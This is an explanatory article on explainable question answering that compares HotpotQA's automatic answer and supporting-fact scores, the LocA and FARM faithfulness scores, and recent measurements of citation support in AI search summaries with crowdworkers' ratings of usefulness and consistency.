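# Do automatic scores track human ratings of answers and explanations in question answering?

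## Explainable question answering and the scores used to judge it

Explainable question answering is the task of answering a question and explaining the answer so that the user can understand and check it. The explanation may be a few sentences from an encyclopaedia, some highlighted words, a paragraph of reasoning or a link. Developers usually score both the answer and the explanation automatically, by comparing them with ones that people wrote beforehand. For a long time, few researchers tested whether these scores match what people think of the same answers and explanations.

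*F1 is Not Enough! Models and Evaluation Towards User-Centered Explainable Question Answering* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2020) reproduces a fairly typical system's output for a question about the size of the desert surrounding Ghanzi, a town in Botswana. Two sentences from Wikipedia are enough to answer it. One places Ghanzi in the middle of the Kalahari Desert, and the other gives the Kalahari's area as 900,000 km². The system correctly answered 900,000 km², but its explanation left out the sentence containing that figure. It included only the sentence placing Ghanzi in the Kalahari and an irrelevant one about the size of Ghanzi itself.

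The explanation tells a reader which desert the question is about, but unless she already knows the size of the Kalahari, she has to take the system's figure on trust. The usual scoring method still gives the system full marks for its answer and 0.5 out of 1 for its explanation, because it found one of the two sentences on the annotators' list and added one that was not there. Schuff and colleagues consider the explanation worthless to the user. That is perhaps a little harsh, since she can look up the size once she knows the desert's name. But a score of 0.5 makes sense only if the two listed sentences are about equally useful, and here the missing one, which gives the size, provides nearly all the useful information.

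The score can also be too low for a useful explanation. Suppose a system gives the area of the wrong desert and displays the sentence from which it took the figure. The explanation lets the reader see the mistake at once, but it scores zero because it shares nothing with the annotators' list. Schuff and colleagues manually examined the outputs of two systems and found answers that came from sentences the systems had not displayed ("silent facts") and displayed sentences unrelated to the answer ("unused facts"). The Ghanzi output has one silent fact and one unused fact.

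### The HotpotQA task

The Ghanzi question comes from HotpotQA, a dataset that Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) built to make systems combine information from more than one document. In the standard version, a system receives a question and the opening paragraphs of ten Wikipedia articles. Two of these contain the information it needs, and the other eight are distractors that a keyword search picked out because they resemble the question. The system must return an answer (yes, no, or text copied from the paragraphs) and a set of supporting facts, which are the sentences it offers as its explanation. In a harder version, the system has to search the opening paragraphs of all Wikipedia articles.

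The annotations came from crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online. Each worker saw two paragraphs, wrote a question that required both, and marked the sentences needed to answer it. Most pairs came from articles joined by a hyperlink; for example, an article on Ghanzi might link to one on the Kalahari. Others came from lists of similar things and were used for comparison questions, such as whether two rock bands had the same number of members. The dataset has 112,779 examples. Yang and colleagues classified 100 of the harder examples by hand. Of these, 42 required the reader to first identify a linking person or place, 27 were comparisons, and 6 needed only one of the two paragraphs.

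Yang and colleagues write that, with the marked sentences, "we can now test the explainability of a model" by comparing its supporting facts with the workers'. This treats similarity to one worker's selection as explainability, and the paper's own figures give some reason for caution. At least three further workers answered each of 1,000 examples and marked the supporting facts themselves. Yang and colleagues then scored the original worker against whichever new response matched best. Even with the best match, the answer and the full set of sentences were both identical in only 52.3% of cases. With partial credit the figure was about 83%, so the workers were hardly picking at random. But they agreed less about supporting facts than about answers, which suggests that an annotated explanation is one good explanation among several.

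### Other forms of explanation, and what users see in 2026

Supporting facts suit questions whose answers lie in a text. Other systems highlight the input words that seem to have influenced the answer most, often as a heat map. Others generate a free-text explanation. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, sorts these into three groups: those that produce the answer first and then justify it, those that produce a justification first and derive the answer from it, and those that produce both together. The order matters because a justification written after the answer cannot have helped produce it. Chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a language model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, also looks like an explanation, although researchers introduced it mainly to make answers more accurate.

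Citations are another form of explanation, and probably the one most people now encounter. Google places AI Overviews, machine-written summaries with links to web pages, above its ordinary search results, and says that more than 2 billion people see them. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026 and got an overview for 13.7% of them, but for 64.7% of those phrased as questions. In May Google announced that it would put more links beside the text they relate to and, on desktop computers, show a preview with the name of the site or page when the user hovers over a link (Budaraju, 2026, *5 new ways to explore the web with generative AI in Search*).

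Moving the link closer to the sentence helps only if the linked page supports the sentence. Xu and colleagues split the overviews into 98,020 separate claims and found no support in the cited pages for 11.0% of them. For *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), Agnoli, Barna and colleagues put about 3,600 health questions to Google in September 2026. They estimated that the cited page supported only 56.7% of the cited statements they could check, with a wide margin of error (45% to 69%). When a parent asked about a child who had bumped their head, the overview included advice to keep the child awake, which appeared on none of the pages it cited. The two rates are not directly comparable because the health questions were longer and harder and the two groups used different automatic checkers.

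Agnoli and colleagues also had a language model grade the overviews against criteria that physicians had written for each question. The grades for accuracy and completeness had a correlation of only .01 with the share of supported statements, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. On short, simple questions, the correlation was still only .06. Overviews without citations scored about as well as those with them. So the problem with the Ghanzi output is not limited to older systems. Readers can still infer almost nothing from the quality of an overview's answer about whether its citations support its statements.

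### Proxy scores and validity

A program called HallOumi labelled the cited statements in those health overviews as supported or unsupported by comparing them with source texts. No one read all 24,060 statements in the overviews. HallOumi's output is a proxy score, an automatically computed number that stands in for a human judgment of quality. A human rating is a person's own judgment of an answer or explanation, expressed as a number, such as how far they agree that it is helpful. A proxy is valid to the degree that it measures what its users want to measure.

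To check the program's validity, Agnoli and colleagues also had people label 100 of the statements, and its labels matched theirs on 81. In 16 of the 19 disagreements, people found support where the program had found none. The program's raw figure of 47.1% supported was therefore too low, and correcting it gave the estimate of 56.7%.

Some proxy scores in question answering are answer-level, meaning they are based only on the answer, for example on whether it matches the reference word for word. Explanation-level scores are based on the explanation, and measure either how many supporting facts match the annotated ones or how closely a written explanation resembles one that a person wrote. Other scores combine the two, including the one used to rank systems on the HotpotQA leaderboard, a public table of results on test questions whose answers the organisers keep secret.

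Developers depend on such scores because they can run one after every change to a system, over thousands of questions, at almost no cost. Two laboratories that run the same score on the same outputs also get the same number. Human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, so researchers often collect them for only a small part of a system's output, as Sun notes. Ratings also depend on who gives them. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, point out that medical terminology may convince a lay reader to accept an explanation that a doctor would recognise as bad reasoning.

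Proxies can still be useful, but their value depends on the assumption that users benefit when a system's score goes up. Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022) state this assumption in *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*. To test it, they collected human ratings of ten systems from the HotpotQA leaderboard and compared them with the scores.

### Four properties of an explanation

Part of the difficulty is that "a good explanation" can mean several things. It can mean one that agrees with an annotated explanation, which the 0.5 for the Ghanzi output measures. It can also mean a plausible one. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and distinguishes it from faithfulness, which is how accurately the explanation reflects the process that led the system to its answer. A good explanation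 can also mean one that helps the user do something, such as decide whether to believe the answer.

Researchers often substitute one of these for another. They commonly use agreement with annotations to measure plausibility, assuming that people will find convincing what other people would have said. That is reasonable up to a point, but Herrewijnen and colleagues object that people explain the same decision in different ways, especially in ambiguous cases, and that scoring against a single reference counts other valid explanations as errors. Treating plausibility as faithfulness is more dangerous. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a convincing explanation, and believes the system reasoned that way. If it didn't, the judge would be better off with an unconvincing explanation.

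A thought experiment from Schuff and colleagues, in which the system changes but the explanation stays the same, shows why neither agreement nor plausibility can establish faithfulness. In the Ghanzi case, system A might work out the answer from the two Kalahari sentences and display exactly those two. System B might display the same two sentences and give the same answer, but only because it memorised the figure in training. Readers would find the explanation equally convincing in both cases, and its overlap with the annotators' list would be the same, since both depend only on the sentences. But the explanation would be faithful only for system A, because B didn't get its answer from those sentences.

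This argument concerns only what is possible, so among real systems the more plausible explanations may still tend to be the more faithful ones. Jacovi and Goldberg nevertheless say that tests of faithfulness should not use human ratings or annotated explanations at all. They argue that anyone who could tell whether an explanation matched how a model works would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Annotations also reflect what people think the model should do, but a wrong answer needs a faithful explanation as much as a right one does.

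A test of faithfulness has to examine more than what the user sees, for instance by deleting the displayed sentences and running the system again to see whether its answer changes. This test has problems with current language models, which, as Herrewijnen and colleagues observe, may ignore the input and answer from memory, or behave oddly when parts of the text are missing, for instance by refusing to answer. They allow that an unchanged answer can be evidence that the explanation was unfaithful, but a changed answer is harder to interpret.

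Helping users does not show that an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system works.

It is less clear whether an explanation must be faithful to help. Herrewijnen and colleagues hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. That seems too strong for the Ghanzi question, because a reader who sees the sentence with the area of the Kalahari can check the number regardless of how the system reached its answer. Their claim is much more convincing for the judge, who needs to know what the prediction was actually based on, and for anyone who uses an explanation to guess how a system will behave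 next time.

Language models have made these distinctions more pressing. In *Towards Transparent AI*, a survey of explanation methods, Palikhe, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that the models' size and complexity widen the gap between explanations that sound right and what the model did. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite experiments in which people found a model's explanations persuasive even when its answer was wrong. In such cases, a high plausibility rating means the explanation could mislead users.

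### The question in testable form

Human ratings can show whether a proxy score rises and falls with a particular rating of the same systems, and whether it varies with that rating more than with other ratings. They cannot settle whether an explanation is faithful.

A developer can conclude that a score measures the quality of explanations only if it varies more closely with people's ratings of the explanations than with their ratings of the answers. Suppose that, among five systems, those with more right answers also select better supporting facts. The overlap between their supporting facts and the annotated ones will then rise with people's ratings of both the explanations and the answers, and so will the number of right answers. The correlation between overlap and explanation ratings wouldn't be enough to show that overlap measures the quality of explanations, because counting right answers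 might predict those ratings just as well.

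## Computing the automatic scores

The HotpotQA leaderboard lists twelve scores for each system, four each for the answers, the supporting facts and the two together. All twelve compare the system's output with what the crowdworkers wrote or marked. Schuff and colleagues proposed two further scores that need no annotations and measure whether the explanation is related to the answer.

### Answers

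HotpotQA's scoring script, *hotpot_evaluate_v1.py*, begins by tidying both the system's answer and the annotated one. It changes capitals to lower case, deletes punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the", and splits the rest into words, or tokens. Exact match (EM) is 1 if the two tidied answers are identical and 0 if they are not. The other three scores give partial credit. If the answers have n tokens in common, then:

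precision = n / (number of tokens in the system's answer)

recall = n / (number of tokens in the annotated answer)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Extra words lower precision and missing words lower recall. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, so it is closer to the lower one. When the predicted and reference answers share no words, all three scores are 0. Answers to yes-or-no questions get no partial credit.

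*Graph-free Multi-hop Reading Comprehension* (Wu, Zhang and Zhao, 2021) reports two mistakes by a system called S2G that show how these scores work. S2G answered "Port Moresby" where the annotated answer was "Port Moresby, Papua New Guinea", which gives a precision of 1, a recall of 2/5 and an F1 of 0.57. It also answered "Peabody Ducks" where the annotated answer was "Ducks", which gives a precision of 1/2, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67. Exact match is 0 in both cases, though most people would probably accept "Peabody Ducks". Such cases are common. S2G failed exact match on 29.2% of the development questions, and Wu and colleagues classified 42% of the failures as incomplete answers and 32% as answers with superfluous words, so about three quarters were in the right place but started or stopped at the wrong word.

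Token overlap can also give wrong answers too much credit. For the Ghanzi question, the system's answer of 900,000 km² scores 1 on every metric. If it had answered 117,910 km², the area of Ghanzi itself, the number would be wrong but F1 would still be 0.5, because the unit matches and makes up half the tokens.

### Supporting facts

The script scores explanations with the same formulas, except that it counts whole sentences instead of words. Let TP be the number of sentences that both the system and the annotators selected, FP the number that only the system selected, and FN the number that only the annotators selected. Then:

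precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

F1 combines precision and recall as before, and exact match is 1 only if FP and FN are both zero. In the Ghanzi output, TP, FP and FN are all 1, so precision, recall and supporting-fact F1 are all 0.5, and exact match is 0.

These formulas don't use the system's answer. If the system had answered 117,910 km² and displayed the same two sentences, its supporting-fact F1 would still be 0.5, even though one of the sentences would show that the answer was wrong.

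### Joint scores

Yang and colleagues wanted a single score that would penalise systems for doing badly on either part of the task. For each question, they multiply the answer score by the supporting-fact score:

joint precision = answer precision × supporting-fact precision

joint recall = answer recall × supporting-fact recall

joint-F1 = 2 × joint precision × joint recall / (joint precision + joint recall)

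Joint exact match is 1 only if the answer and the set of sentences are both exactly right. For the Ghanzi output, joint precision and joint recall are both 1 × 1/2, so joint-F1 is 0.5 and joint exact match is 0. The answer does not appear in the explanation, but this does not affect either score.

The script multiplies the answer and supporting-fact scores for each question before averaging over the questions. Two systems could each get half of their answers and half of their explanations completely right, and the rest completely wrong. Average joint-F1 would be 0.5 for the system if its right explanations go with its right answers, and 0 if they go with its wrong answers. Both systems would have the same answer-F1 and supporting-fact F1, so joint-F1 contains some information that the separate averages lack.

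Joint-F1 multiplies the precisions of the answer and the explanation, and separately their recalls, so it can also give different scores to explanations that have the same F1 on their own. For example, the answer "Peabody Ducks" has a precision of 1/2 and a recall of 1. An explanation with both annotated sentences and two unnecessary ones has the same precision and recall, which gives a joint-F1 of 0.4. An explanation with only one of the two annotated sentences has a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/2, which gives a joint-F1 of 0.5. Each explanation has an F1 of 0.67 on its own. There is no obvious reason why an answer that is too long should score higher with an explanation that is too short.

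### LocA: is the answer in the explanation?

The answer-location score, or LocA, measures how often the answer appears in the sentences that the system displays. Schuff and colleagues introduced it in 2020 because they thought that users would be confused by an answer from somewhere else. Let A be the total number of answers, I the number located inside the displayed sentences and O the number located in other sentences. Then:

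LocA = (I/A) / (1 + O/A) = I / (A + O)

The numerator is the share of answers inside the explanation, and the denominator lowers the score further for answers outside it. LocA is 1 if all the answers are inside. If every answer is either inside or outside and p is the share inside, the formula becomes p / (2 − p), so a system with 80% of its answers inside scores 0.67.

For the Ghanzi output alone, I = 0, O = 1 and A = 1, so LocA is 0. The wrong answer of 117,910 km² with the same two sentences would get a LocA of 1 and a joint-F1 of 0.25. Joint-F1 is therefore higher for the output with the right answer, while LocA is higher for the one whose answer the reader can check.

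Schuff and colleagues' baseline was a system that Qi and colleagues built in 2019. On HotpotQA's development questions, 67.48% of its answers were inside the explanation and 11.55% were outside, so LocA was 0.6748 / 1.1155 = 0.605. The remaining 21% were neither, but they still count towards A. Some answers come from article titles, which never count as supporting facts, and a plain yes or no presumably has no location in the text. Even if the system had moved every outside answer into its explanation, its LocA would have been only 0.79.

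### FARM: does the explanation affect the answer?

An answer can appear in the explanation even if the system got it from somewhere else. The fact-removal score, or FARM, turns the deletion test for faithfulness into a number. The procedure for a chosen number k is:

1. Run the system on the full text of each question and record the answer.
2. Delete up to k of the sentences it displayed, starting with those it considered most relevant, and run it again. The share of questions whose answer changes is c_rel(k).
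3. Restore the text, delete up to k of the sentences it did not display, and run it once more. The share of questions whose answer changes is c_irr(k).

The score is then:

FARM(k) = c_rel(k) / (1 + c_irr(k))

A system gets the ideal score of 1 if deleting displayed sentences always changes the answer and deleting other sentences never does. For the 2019 baseline with k = 4, the answer changed for 77.06% of questions in step 2 and 16.39% in step 3, so FARM(4) was 0.7706 / 1.1639 = 0.662.

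Schuff and colleagues chose k = 4 because they took it to be the largest number of sentences in any annotated explanation, but the example Yang and colleagues use to introduce the dataset has a five-sentence explanation. This error hardly matters, because explanations average about 2.4 sentences and k = 4 is usually enough to remove the whole explanation. However, it removes only four of the roughly 39 other sentences, so FARM compares the effect of removing a whole explanation with the effect of removing a small part of everything else.

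The formula is also fairly lenient. If a system changes its answer every time, no matter which sentences are removed, c_rel and c_irr are both 1 and FARM is 0.5, even though the displayed sentences matter no more than the others. Subtracting c_irr from c_rel would give zero here, which seems more sensible.

Computing FARM for the Ghanzi output requires running the system again without the displayed sentences. The answer might stay the same, because the sentence with the figure would still be there, or it might change, because the remaining text would no longer identify the desert the question was about. Schuff explains in a doctoral dissertation that the leaderboard study left FARM out because it had the systems' predictions but not the systems themselves. LocA needs only the predictions and the text.

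### When the scores disagree

Schuff and colleagues also built three systems intended to tie answers more closely to explanations. The first, Select & Forget, chooses its supporting facts and then blanks out every other sentence before looking for an answer. The second has an extra term in its training objective that penalises mismatched answers and explanations. The third combines both methods.

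| System | Joint-F1 | LocA | FARM(4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 baseline | 0.525 | 0.605 | 0.662 |
| Select & Forget | 0.507 | 0.706 | 0.755 |
| Extra training term | 0.497 | 0.679 | 0.733 |
| Both | 0.490 | 0.756 | 0.766 |

A developer choosing by joint-F1 would keep the baseline, but one choosing by LocA or FARM would replace it with the combined system. The scores alone cannot show which choice is right, so Schuff and colleagues tested three of the four systems with users.

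The extra training term raised supporting-fact recall from 0.85 to 0.93 but lowered precision from 0.78 to 0.67, so the system displayed more sentences, including more unnecessary ones. This makes the answer more likely to be among them. Schuff and colleagues also chose the settings for this term by looking at the percentage of answers inside the explanation, which is the numerator of LocA. Some of the improvement in LocA is therefore expected from this tuning, whether or not the explanations got better.

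### Scores of the leaderboard systems

For the leaderboard study, Schuff and colleagues scored 24 submitted systems on the secret test questions. They also built five synthetic systems from the annotations to see how the scores behave in extreme cases. One returns the annotated answer, with every sentence in all ten paragraphs as its explanation. Another returns random words from the text as its answer, with the annotated sentences as its explanation. The table below contains the ten systems they later showed to people, three others for comparison (HGN-large, S2G-plus and S2G-base) and the five synthetic ones.

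| System | Answer-F1 | Supporting-fact F1 | Joint-F1 | LocA | Sentences displayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FE2H on ALBERT | 0.844 | 0.891 | 0.765 | 0.982 | 2.30 |
| S2G-plus | 0.822 | 0.887 | 0.744 | 0.126 | 2.28 |
| HGN-large | 0.822 | 0.885 | 0.742 | 0.972 | 2.30 |
| AMGN | 0.828 | 0.881 | 0.742 | 0.955 | 2.22 |
| Longformer | 0.813 | 0.883 | 0.732 | 0.715 | 2.33 |
| S2G-large | 0.802 | 0.876 | 0.723 | 0.119 | 2.31 |
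| HGN | 0.794 | 0.873 | 0.710 | 0.968 | 2.36 |
| S2G-base | 0.770 | 0.872 | 0.695 | 0.123 | 2.33 |
| Text-CAN | 0.740 | 0.858 | 0.660 | 0.921 | 2.33 |
| SAE | 0.728 | 0.828 | 0.629 | 0.865 | 2.38 |
| IRC | 0.725 | 0.794 | 0.592 | 0.769 | 2.94 |
| GRN | 0.667 | 0.841 | 0.585 | 0.889 | 2.37 |
| DecompRC | 0.698 | 0.594 | 0.452 | 0.125 | 1.36 |
| Annotated answers and sentences | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 2.43 |
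| Annotated answers, all sentences | 1.000 | 0.118 | 0.118 | 0.998 | 41.26 |
| Annotated answers, random sentences | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.032 | 2.43 |
| Random answers, annotated sentences | 0.019 | 1.000 | 0.019 | 0.121 | 2.43 |
| Random answers and sentences | 0.019 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.107 | 2.43 |

The easiest way to get a high LocA is to display every sentence. The annotated answers score 0.998 whether they come with the two or three sentences that the crowdworkers marked or with all 41. A reader shown all 41 still has to find the relevant ones, which is most of the work that an explanation should save. Supporting-fact F1 detects this because precision falls sharply, but recall alone does not. FARM doesn't seem to help much either. If a system displays every sentence, step 3 has no others to delete, so c_irr is zero.

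Schuff and colleagues therefore included the length of the explanation as a score, counting both sentences and words. Unlike with the other scores, neither a high nor a low value is clearly better, because a very short explanation may omit something the reader needs and a very long one may make it hard to find. Apart from DecompRC, the real systems all display between 2.1 and 2.9 sentences on average, so any relation between length and human ratings will depend heavily on the one synthetic system that displays 41.

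### The S2G systems

The LocA values of the three S2G systems look wrong. S2G-plus and HGN-large score almost the same on every other measure in the table, but S2G-plus has a LocA of 0.126 and HGN-large has 0.972. If every answer counts as either inside or outside the explanation, these values mean that about 22% of S2G-plus's answers were inside, compared with 99% of HGN-large's.

That is hard to reconcile with the other scores. The annotated sentences almost always contain the annotated answer. If a question has two annotated sentences and a system's explanation omits the one with the answer, its supporting-fact F1 for that question is at most 0.67. A system that usually answered correctly but left the answer out of most of its explanations could hardly average 0.89.

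S2G's design makes such a low value even less plausible. The system Wu and colleagues describe first selects its supporting sentences, then masks the words in all other sentences while it looks for the answer. Its published scores differ slightly from those on the leaderboard, but the name and general level match, so the entries are probably versions of the same system. Select & Forget works similarly, and only 1.5% of its answers were outside its explanations.

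A fault in the calculation seems more likely. The original LocA used the answer's position in the text. Schuff and colleagues did not have the positions for the leaderboard systems, so they searched the displayed sentences for the answer's wording. This search can miss an answer because of a trivial difference in spelling or format.

Letter case is one possible explanation. The official script ignores capitals, so a system could submit all its answers in lower case without losing points. But a case-sensitive search would not find "port moresby" in a sentence about Port Moresby. It would find only answers that originally had no capitals. In a sample of 100 HotpotQA answers that Yang and colleagues classified, 23 were numbers, adjectives, common nouns or a yes or no, and most of the rest were names. That 23% is close to the 21–22% implied by the S2G scores, although the match could be a coincidence.

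All this is inference, and it can't be checked against the analysis code because the leaderboard paper gives only a placeholder address for it. Schuff and colleagues treat S2G-large's low LocA as a real disagreement between scores. DecompRC has almost the same LocA (0.125), but it displays so few sentences that its low score could be partly genuine. People rated ten systems, including these two, so one or two doubtful values may affect every comparison between LocA and the ratings.

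### How the scores depend on one another

The twelve leaderboard scores are far from independent. F1 is calculated from precision and recall, and the joint scores are products of the answer and supporting-fact scores. For any one question, joint precision cannot be higher than answer precision or supporting-fact precision, and the same is true of recall. If an answer shares no words with the annotated one, all its joint scores are zero, however good the explanation is.

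Better answers raise joint-F1 even if the explanations stay the same, so a correlation between joint-F1 and people's ratings may reflect only the answers. The two length scores are almost duplicates, because nearly every system's explanations average around 24 words per sentence.

LocA does not use the annotations, but in practice it is related to the other scores. A system that returns the annotated answer and the annotated sentences will almost always have its answer inside its explanation. Systems also tend to get the answer and the explanation right together. Schuff and colleagues found that the 2019 baseline gave an exactly correct answer 51.5% of the time when it displayed all the annotated sentences, and 25.8% of the time when it displayed none of them. For Select & Forget the figures were 50.4% and 20.6%. Select & Forget was sometimes right even though it had blanked out all the annotated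 sentences. It may have guessed some yes-or-no questions, or found other sentences that were good enough. Only 1.8% of its outputs were of this kind, so they cannot have affected its averages much.

The table below shows what each score requires, what it rewards, and how a developer could raise it without making the system more useful.

| Score | What it requires | What it rewards | How to game it |
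|---|---|---|---|
| Answer exact match | System's answer and annotated answer | The same wording, apart from capitals, punctuation and articles | Learn where annotators usually begin and end an answer |
| Answer precision, recall and F1 | System's answer and annotated answer | Shared words | Include likely words, such as the right unit; for recall, give a longer answer |
| Supporting-fact exact match, precision, recall and F1 | Displayed sentences and annotated sentences | Choosing the sentences that the annotators chose | Predict the annotators' choices without using them to find the answer; for recall, display everything |
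| Joint scores | All of the above | Good answers together with the annotated sentences | Improve the answers and leave the explanations alone |
| LocA | System's answer, displayed sentences and source text; no annotations | Answers that appear in the explanation | Display more sentences |
| FARM(k) | The running system and its source text; no annotations | Answers that change when displayed sentences disappear, but not when others do | Display everything; a system that changes its answer after any deletion also gets 0.5 |
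| Number of sentences or words | Displayed sentences | Nothing in itself, since neither longer nor shorter is always better | Add or remove sentences |

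## Collecting the human ratings

Schuff and colleagues had 75 people rate answers and explanations from fifteen of the leaderboard systems. Their 2020 user study had covered only three systems and the annotations.

Ten of the fifteen systems were real. They ranged from FE2H on ALBERT, then first on the leaderboard, to GRN in 63rd place, and included DecompRC, which was unranked. The other five were the synthetic systems built from the annotations. A random answer was a piece of the source text with as many words as the annotated answer. Random sentences came from articles that contained no annotated sentences. Real systems that answer well usually explain well too, so ratings of real systems alone could hardly show whether people were responding to the answer or the explanation. The synthetic systems can pair a right answer with a useless explanation, or a wrong answer with a useful one.

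### Who rates

Schuff and colleagues recruited crowdworkers in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each needed the platform's "Master" qualification and an approval rate above 90% for earlier work, and nobody could take part twice. The study also included two attention checks to catch people who had probably not read the question or the explanation.

The crowdworkers were lay readers, though practised at this kind of task. Ratings depend on who gives them. Schuff and colleagues point out that analysts with time to spare may value a completeness that would be a nuisance to someone who has to decide in seconds. The ratings can therefore show whether a score matches the opinions of people like these crowdworkers. They seem a sensible group to ask about general-knowledge questions based on Wikipedia, but a developer of a system for tax lawyers would need ratings from tax lawyers.

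### What the raters see

The rating form showed the question, the system's answer and the sentences the system had chosen, each under the title of its article. In the example Schuff and colleagues reproduce, the question is what the Ukrainian spirit Horilka is made from, "like cereal". The system answers "distilled from grain". It displays two sentences, one saying that Horilka usually comes from grain and another defining a cereal as a grass grown for its grain.

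Participants did not see the annotated answer or the rest of the source text, and they were told to use only the system's explanation and not to search the internet. Their correctness ratings are therefore guesses based on the displayed sentences and what they already knew, rather than checks against the truth. A user deciding whether to believe an answer is in a similar position.

### The wording of the questions

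Participants responded to three statements about every output:

- **Correctness:** "The answer is correct."
- **Utility:** "The explanation helps me to decide if the answer is correct."
- **Consistency:** The system's explanation "helps me to understand how the model came up with its answer."

For correctness they chose between "incorrect" and "correct". For utility and consistency they chose a number from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

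Someone who takes the utility statement literally should agree with it even when the explanation proves the answer wrong, since such an explanation also helps with the decision. The consistency statement is harder to answer because participants saw only the output. They could judge only whether the answer seemed to follow from the sentences, which is plausibility rather than faithfulness. One participant commented after finishing, "I never totally felt like I knew how the system worked".

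Small differences in wording can change the question people answer. *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations* (Tan, 2022) compares the instructions for two datasets in which people marked the words that justified calling a film review positive or negative. One asked for the most important words that would tell someone to see the film or not to see it, and the other asked for all words that reflected the sentiment. A complaint about the popcorn might fit the second instruction but not the first. These people were writing explanations rather than rating them, but wording matters for ratings too, because asking whether an explanation is "convincing" is different from asking whether it helps. Tan recommends publishing the full instructions.

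Tan also points to psychological research showing that people are often wrong about their own mental processes. Participants who rate "Helps me to decide" are reporting on such a process, so a high utility rating does not show that they decided better.

After the last question, participants filled in a usability questionnaire, the Usability Metric for User Experience, about the system as a whole. It has four statements, each with a seven-point scale: that the system meets the user's requirements (Q1), that using it is frustrating (Q2), that it is easy to use (Q3) and that correcting things with it takes too much time (Q4). The standard scoring reverses the two negative statements and converts the total to a scale from 0 to 100:

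usability = 100 × [(Q1 − 1) + (7 − Q2) + (Q3 − 1) + (7 − Q4)] / 24

A participant who answers 6, 2, 6 and 3 gives the system a score of 79. For the last question, participants rated how much mental effort it took to decide whether the system's answers were correct, on a nine-point scale from "very, very low" to "very, very high". The form also recorded how long each question took.

### How many ratings, and of how many systems

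Each participant saw only one system and rated its output for 25 questions, drawn at random from a pool of 100 test questions and shown in random order. With five participants per system, each system received 125 ratings on each of the three statements, but only five usability scores and five effort ratings.

The random draw let Schuff and colleagues cover more questions without tiring anyone, but two people who rated the same system mostly rated different questions. If the draws were independent, about 76 of the 100 questions received at least one rating for a given system, and only about 37 received two or more. Some systems will also have got easier questions by chance. That could have affected the ratings, because participants said they took difficulty into account; one was impressed that a system had managed a "tricky question". Giving everyone the same 25 questions would have removed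 this problem, but the study would then have covered only those 25.

Schuff and colleagues checked whether 100 questions were enough by simulating the study with smaller sets. With as few as 20 questions, the correlations between the ratings and joint-F1 were within 0.04 of the values for all 100, so more questions would probably have changed little. But the simulation kept the same people throughout, so we can't tell from it whether five people per system were enough.

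Schuff and colleagues had each participant rate only one system, so the raters of different systems may not have been equally strict. A system that happens to get strict raters looks worse than it is. If each participant had rated several systems, strict and lenient people would have affected all of them alike, and comparisons between systems would have been fairer. Schuff and colleagues decided against this because a mediocre explanation may look better after a terrible one, and because a usability questionnaire makes little sense for someone who has just used four systems.

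The usability scores suggest that this happened. The system that returned the annotated answers and sentences scored 83.3, below seven of the ten real systems and below the one that displayed all 41 sentences (85.8). The five people who got the annotated output were probably harder to please, since people are unlikely to prefer more mistakes or 39 unnecessary sentences.

### An error in the correctness ratings

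The average correctness ratings in the current version of the leaderboard paper cannot be right as described. A note gives the scale as 0 to 2. Random answers average 1.0, which would put them halfway between wrong and right, while AMGN and DecompRC, two competent systems, average 0.9.

The two options on the rating form are numbered 1 for incorrect and 2 for correct, so the lowest possible average is 1. The random answers' average of 1.0 therefore means that participants rejected nearly all of them. The standard deviation of 0.43 that Schuff and colleagues report for correctness also fits this numbering, because options two points apart would have produced roughly twice as much spread.

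Schuff and colleagues posted the first version of the paper in October 2022 as *How (Not) To Evaluate Explanation Quality*. It gives unrounded averages of 1.840 for AMGN and 1.736 for DecompRC, while the later version gives 0.9 for both. Half of the earlier averages is 0.920 and 0.868, which both round to 0.9. The other thirteen averages agree between the versions, so somebody seems to have halved these two by mistake, perhaps while trying to rescale the column.

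Schuff's dissertation repeats the table with the same two values and the same note. Its list of publications links to data for four other papers, including *F1 is Not Enough!*, but not for this one. Without the individual ratings, nobody outside the project can be sure whether the published correlations were also calculated from the halved values.

Subtracting 1 from the first version's averages gives the share of answers that participants rated correct, so 1.840 for AMGN becomes 84%.

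### What the averages show

The table uses these converted figures for correctness.

| System | Rated correct | Utility (1–7) | Consistency (1–7) | Usability (0–100) | Mental effort (1–9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FE2H on ALBERT | 88% | 6.2 | 6.3 | 97.5 | 4.0 |
| AMGN | 84% | 5.6 | 5.8 | 86.7 | 5.8 |
| Longformer | 86% | 6.3 | 5.9 | 86.7 | 5.0 |
| S2G-large | 85% | 6.1 | 6.1 | 88.3 | 4.0 |
| HGN | 86% | 6.3 | 6.3 | 90.0 | 4.2 |
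| Text-CAN | 90% | 6.3 | 6.0 | 86.7 | 4.6 |
| SAE | 82% | 6.3 | 5.8 | 86.7 | 4.2 |
| IRC | 81% | 6.3 | 6.0 | 83.3 | 5.8 |
| GRN | 71% | 5.8 | 5.4 | 68.3 | 4.8 |
| DecompRC | 74% | 4.8 | 5.0 | 78.3 | 5.8 |
| Annotated answers and sentences | 96% | 6.2 | 6.1 | 83.3 | 5.6 |
| Annotated answers, all sentences | 80% | 5.6 | 5.0 | 85.8 | 5.8 |
| Annotated answers, random sentences | 66% | 2.4 | 2.3 | 15.8 | 7.8 |
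| Random answers, annotated sentences | 4% | 5.4 | 2.1 | 20.8 | 4.6 |
| Random answers and sentences | 2% | 2.9 | 2.4 | 23.3 | 5.2 |

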